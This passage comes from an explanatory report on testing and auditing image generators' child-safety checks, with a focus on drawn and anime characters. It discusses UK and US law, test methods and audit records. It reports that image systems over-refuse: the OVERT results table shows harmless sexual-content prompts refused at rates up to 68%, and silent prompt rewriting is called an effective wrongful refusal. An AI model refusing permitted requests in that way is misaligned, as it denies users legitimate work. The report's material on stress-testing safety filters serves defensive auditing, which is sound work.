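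Two other parts of the act, which didn't take effect with the testing power, will make authorization more important. One is the new offense of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child sexual abuse images. It carries a maximum sentence of five years and won't criminalize AI developers, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). But a tester who deliberately retrained a model to find out how much abuse material it could produce would be adapting it, and good intentions alone might not be a defense.

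The other extends an existing ban on guides to abusing children so that it also covers advice on creating these images. A tester's detailed notes on which requests succeeded could conceivably count as such advice. Ministers can provide a testing defense for this offense, among others, so an authorization should cover written records as well as pictures.

The United States has no equivalent. Federal law doesn't protect companies or researchers who test models for this material, according to *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, an undated Tech Policy Press article about a possible legal safe harbor. Pfefferkorn told the outlet that the law should encourage companies to make models used by tens of millions of people as safe as they can.

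Bills in Congress have addressed narrower problems. The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* would create a voluntary framework and limited liability protection for companies that screen training data for CSAM, which is different from asking a model to make new images, according to congress.wiki. The *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, which the Senate sent to the House in May 2026, would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement, according to BillTrack50.

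The argument for a safe harbor is that companies can't fix failures they aren't allowed to look for. The main objection is that testers would create more of the material, which could leak, and that offenders might pretend to be testers. Britain answers much of this objection by naming the testers and setting enforceable conditions. But its system may leave out small companies and independent researchers, who would find it harder than large developers to get authorization.

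### Testing without making forbidden images

An operator can learn a good deal about its system without an exemption, most simply by testing each check separately on lawful pictures. It can test the sexual-content check on lawful sexual drawings of unmistakable adults and ordinary drawings of everyone else, and the age check on ordinary drawings of children, teenagers and adults in everyday clothes.

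The operator can then combine the results. If the sexual-content check catches 95% of sexual images and the age check catches 90% of minors, the two-step system should miss 100 to 150 of every 1,000 forbidden images, whether or not the errors are independent. This range is useful only if both checks work as well on forbidden images as they did on the lawful ones. They may not, because an age check that relies on clothing or a visible face could do worse when a picture shows neither.

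In **text-only refusal tests**, the operator disconnects the image generator, sends written requests to the prompt check and records which ones it refuses. The forbidden requests should be short and plain, because detailed sexual writing about a child can itself be illegal in some countries. Each should be paired with a harmless request that uses similar words, such as one for a class photograph or a swimming lesson. Comparing the results shows whether the check can tell harmful requests from harmless ones or is only matching words like "school".

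An outside auditor usually can't disconnect the generator on a live service, so the auditor should send only harmless requests. The operator can run forbidden requests on a separate copy of the prompt check while the auditor watches.

A clean result from a small test is weak evidence. If a check lets through a share *r* of forbidden requests, the chance that *n* independent test requests will reveal at least one failure is:

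1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a check fails on average once in 1,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of revealing a failure. The operator would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance. Slight rewordings of the same request add less than these figures suggest, because they are likely to succeed or fail together.

Text tests can't show how old a character will look in the finished picture. To test that, the operator needs harmless drawings of characters whose age is unclear, and people to judge how old they look. It could commission new characters in ordinary scenes and have each one drawn several times, changing only the face shape, sex or skin tone. If the age check flags a woman with light skin but not the same woman with dark skin, the pose and clothes can't explain the difference.

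The panel should include both anime fans and newcomers, and women and men of different ages and ethnic backgrounds, preferably from several of the countries where the service operates. Its size matters when a drawing is close to the limit. If 20% of all viewers would take a character for a minor, the figure from a random panel of 50 could easily fall between 9% and 31%. With 200 people, the range narrows to about 14% to 26%. An operator could show every drawing to 50 people and reserve the larger panel for close calls.

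The test needs to include the disputed drawings. Kireev and colleagues left out the few pictures on which their labelers still disagreed, which made little difference in a collection of ordinary web images. In an anime test, disputed drawings could be a large part of the set, and they are the cases the operator most needs to understand.

Testers can use **a harmless substitute for the forbidden combination** to check how the parts of a system work together. Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing children from the training data would stop a model from combining children with another concept it had learned. They used a child wearing glasses in place of abuse material. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses, how old the child looked, and whether the picture was photorealistic or fictional.

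An operator could borrow this idea by temporarily setting a private copy of its system to refuse images of minors doing something easy to define, such as holding an umbrella. Testers could then check whether an age given in an earlier message reaches the image check, or whether a redrawn picture skips a step. They would learn little about how well the system recognizes sexual content, which is much harder to define. The test is therefore better for finding broken connections between parts of the system than for estimating how many forbidden images will get through.

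### Published measurements of over-refusal

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe *OVERT* as the first large test of over-refusal in image generators. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, in nine categories such as violence, privacy and sexual content, and 1,785 harmful prompts for comparison. They tested five systems on 200 of the harmless prompts per category, but used fewer for one system that they had to check by hand.

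On average, the systems refused between 2.0% and 51.7% of the harmless prompts. The table gives the results for sexual content, the category closest to the problem of drawn characters.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3, through the developer interface | 34% | 98.5% |
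| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with an added image filter | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Across all the categories, systems that were safer on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). But DALL-E 3, used through ChatGPT, refused every harmful sexual prompt, as Imagen 3 did, while refusing only about half as many harmless ones. An operator whose system wrongly refuses many prompts may therefore be able to reduce those refusals without making the system less safe.

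These percentages don't describe everyday use. The researchers kept only the prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, so the set is unusually difficult. They also set FLUX1.1 Pro's tolerance for risky content to the lowest level. All five systems date from 2023 and 2024, several generations ago. The benchmark has no category for anime or for characters' ages, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a current generator refuses a harmless drawing of a young-looking woman.

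The study paired harmless prompts with harmful ones, a method still worth copying because it exposes failures that a test with only one kind of prompt would miss. On illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts but only 58.4% of the harmful ones. One system rejected a harmless video-game scene about smuggling but accepted the more realistic, harmful version.

Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting the harmless prompts to avoid refusals. For sexual content, DALL-E 3's refusal rate through ChatGPT fell from 36.5% to 7%, but Imagen 3 still refused about half. Only 66% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. An artist whose request the system silently rewrites may therefore get a picture she didn't ask for, which is effectively a wrongful refusal.

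### What an auditor should ask for

An operator's average error rate is a poor summary of how its system treats different users and characters. An auditor should ask for the written rule, the current thresholds and the following records.

| Record | Useful comparison | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases and wrongful refusals by style | Chibi, school comedy, realistic 3D and other common styles | Most errors come from one style |
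| Both error rates by sex and skin tone | The same character with only that feature changed | The check treats otherwise identical drawings differently |
| Viewer disagreement | The panel's answers for each drawing and the system's decision | The system refuses characters whom nearly everyone sees as adults |
| Appeal outcomes | Successful appeals by style and reason for refusal | Reviewers keep reversing the same kind of decision |
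| Changes after updates | Results on the same test set before and after | New failures, even if the average hasn't changed |

Suppose a test has 1,000 ordinary drawings of minors, 200 of them in a polished 3D style. If the age check flags 60% of the 3D characters and 97.5% of the others, its overall rate is a respectable 90%. But 80 of its 100 misses are in the 3D style, and a service that specialized in that style would miss about 40% of drawn minors, four times the overall miss rate.

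The test also needs enough drawings of each group. If it includes only 50 drawings of dark-skinned girls and the check misses five, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. An auditor who sees a miss rate of 10% for every group shouldn't conclude that the system treats them equally until the operator has tested many more drawings.

Appeals come only from people who chose to complain. If 240 of 300 appeals succeed, reviewers have found 240 mistakes, but that doesn't show that 80% of all refusals were wrong. A very low number of appeals doesn't prove that mistakes are rare either, since the appeal form may be hard to find or users may have given up on it.

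Missed cases are harder to find in live use. The two-step system in the worked example releases 988,438 images, of which 145 are forbidden, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Reviewers would do better to sample the 17,238 images that the sexual-content check flagged and the age check cleared. That group contains 95 of the missed cases, or five or six in every 1,000. The other 50 are among the 971,200 images that the sexual-content check never flagged, and a small random sample is very unlikely to include any of them. The operator should agree with its lawyers beforehand what reviewers must do if they find a forbidden image, including whether they have to report it.

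An operator should repeat its tests whenever it changes the generator, a check or a threshold. A new generator can make characters look older or younger even if the checks stay the same. For instance, when Creţu and colleagues removed children from a model's training data, prompts for "woman" and "mother" became less likely to produce young women. A developer might welcome that change in a service that allows adult content, but it would also affect ordinary images such as family portraits and office comedies.

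The auditor should compare the results from before and after an update picture by picture. An update could fix 40 mistakes and introduce 40 new ones without changing the average, and artists could find that characters accepted the week before are now refused. The operator should also keep part of the test set away from the people who build the checks. Otherwise they may gradually adjust the system to the test drawings, which would raise its scores without improving its decisions about new characters.
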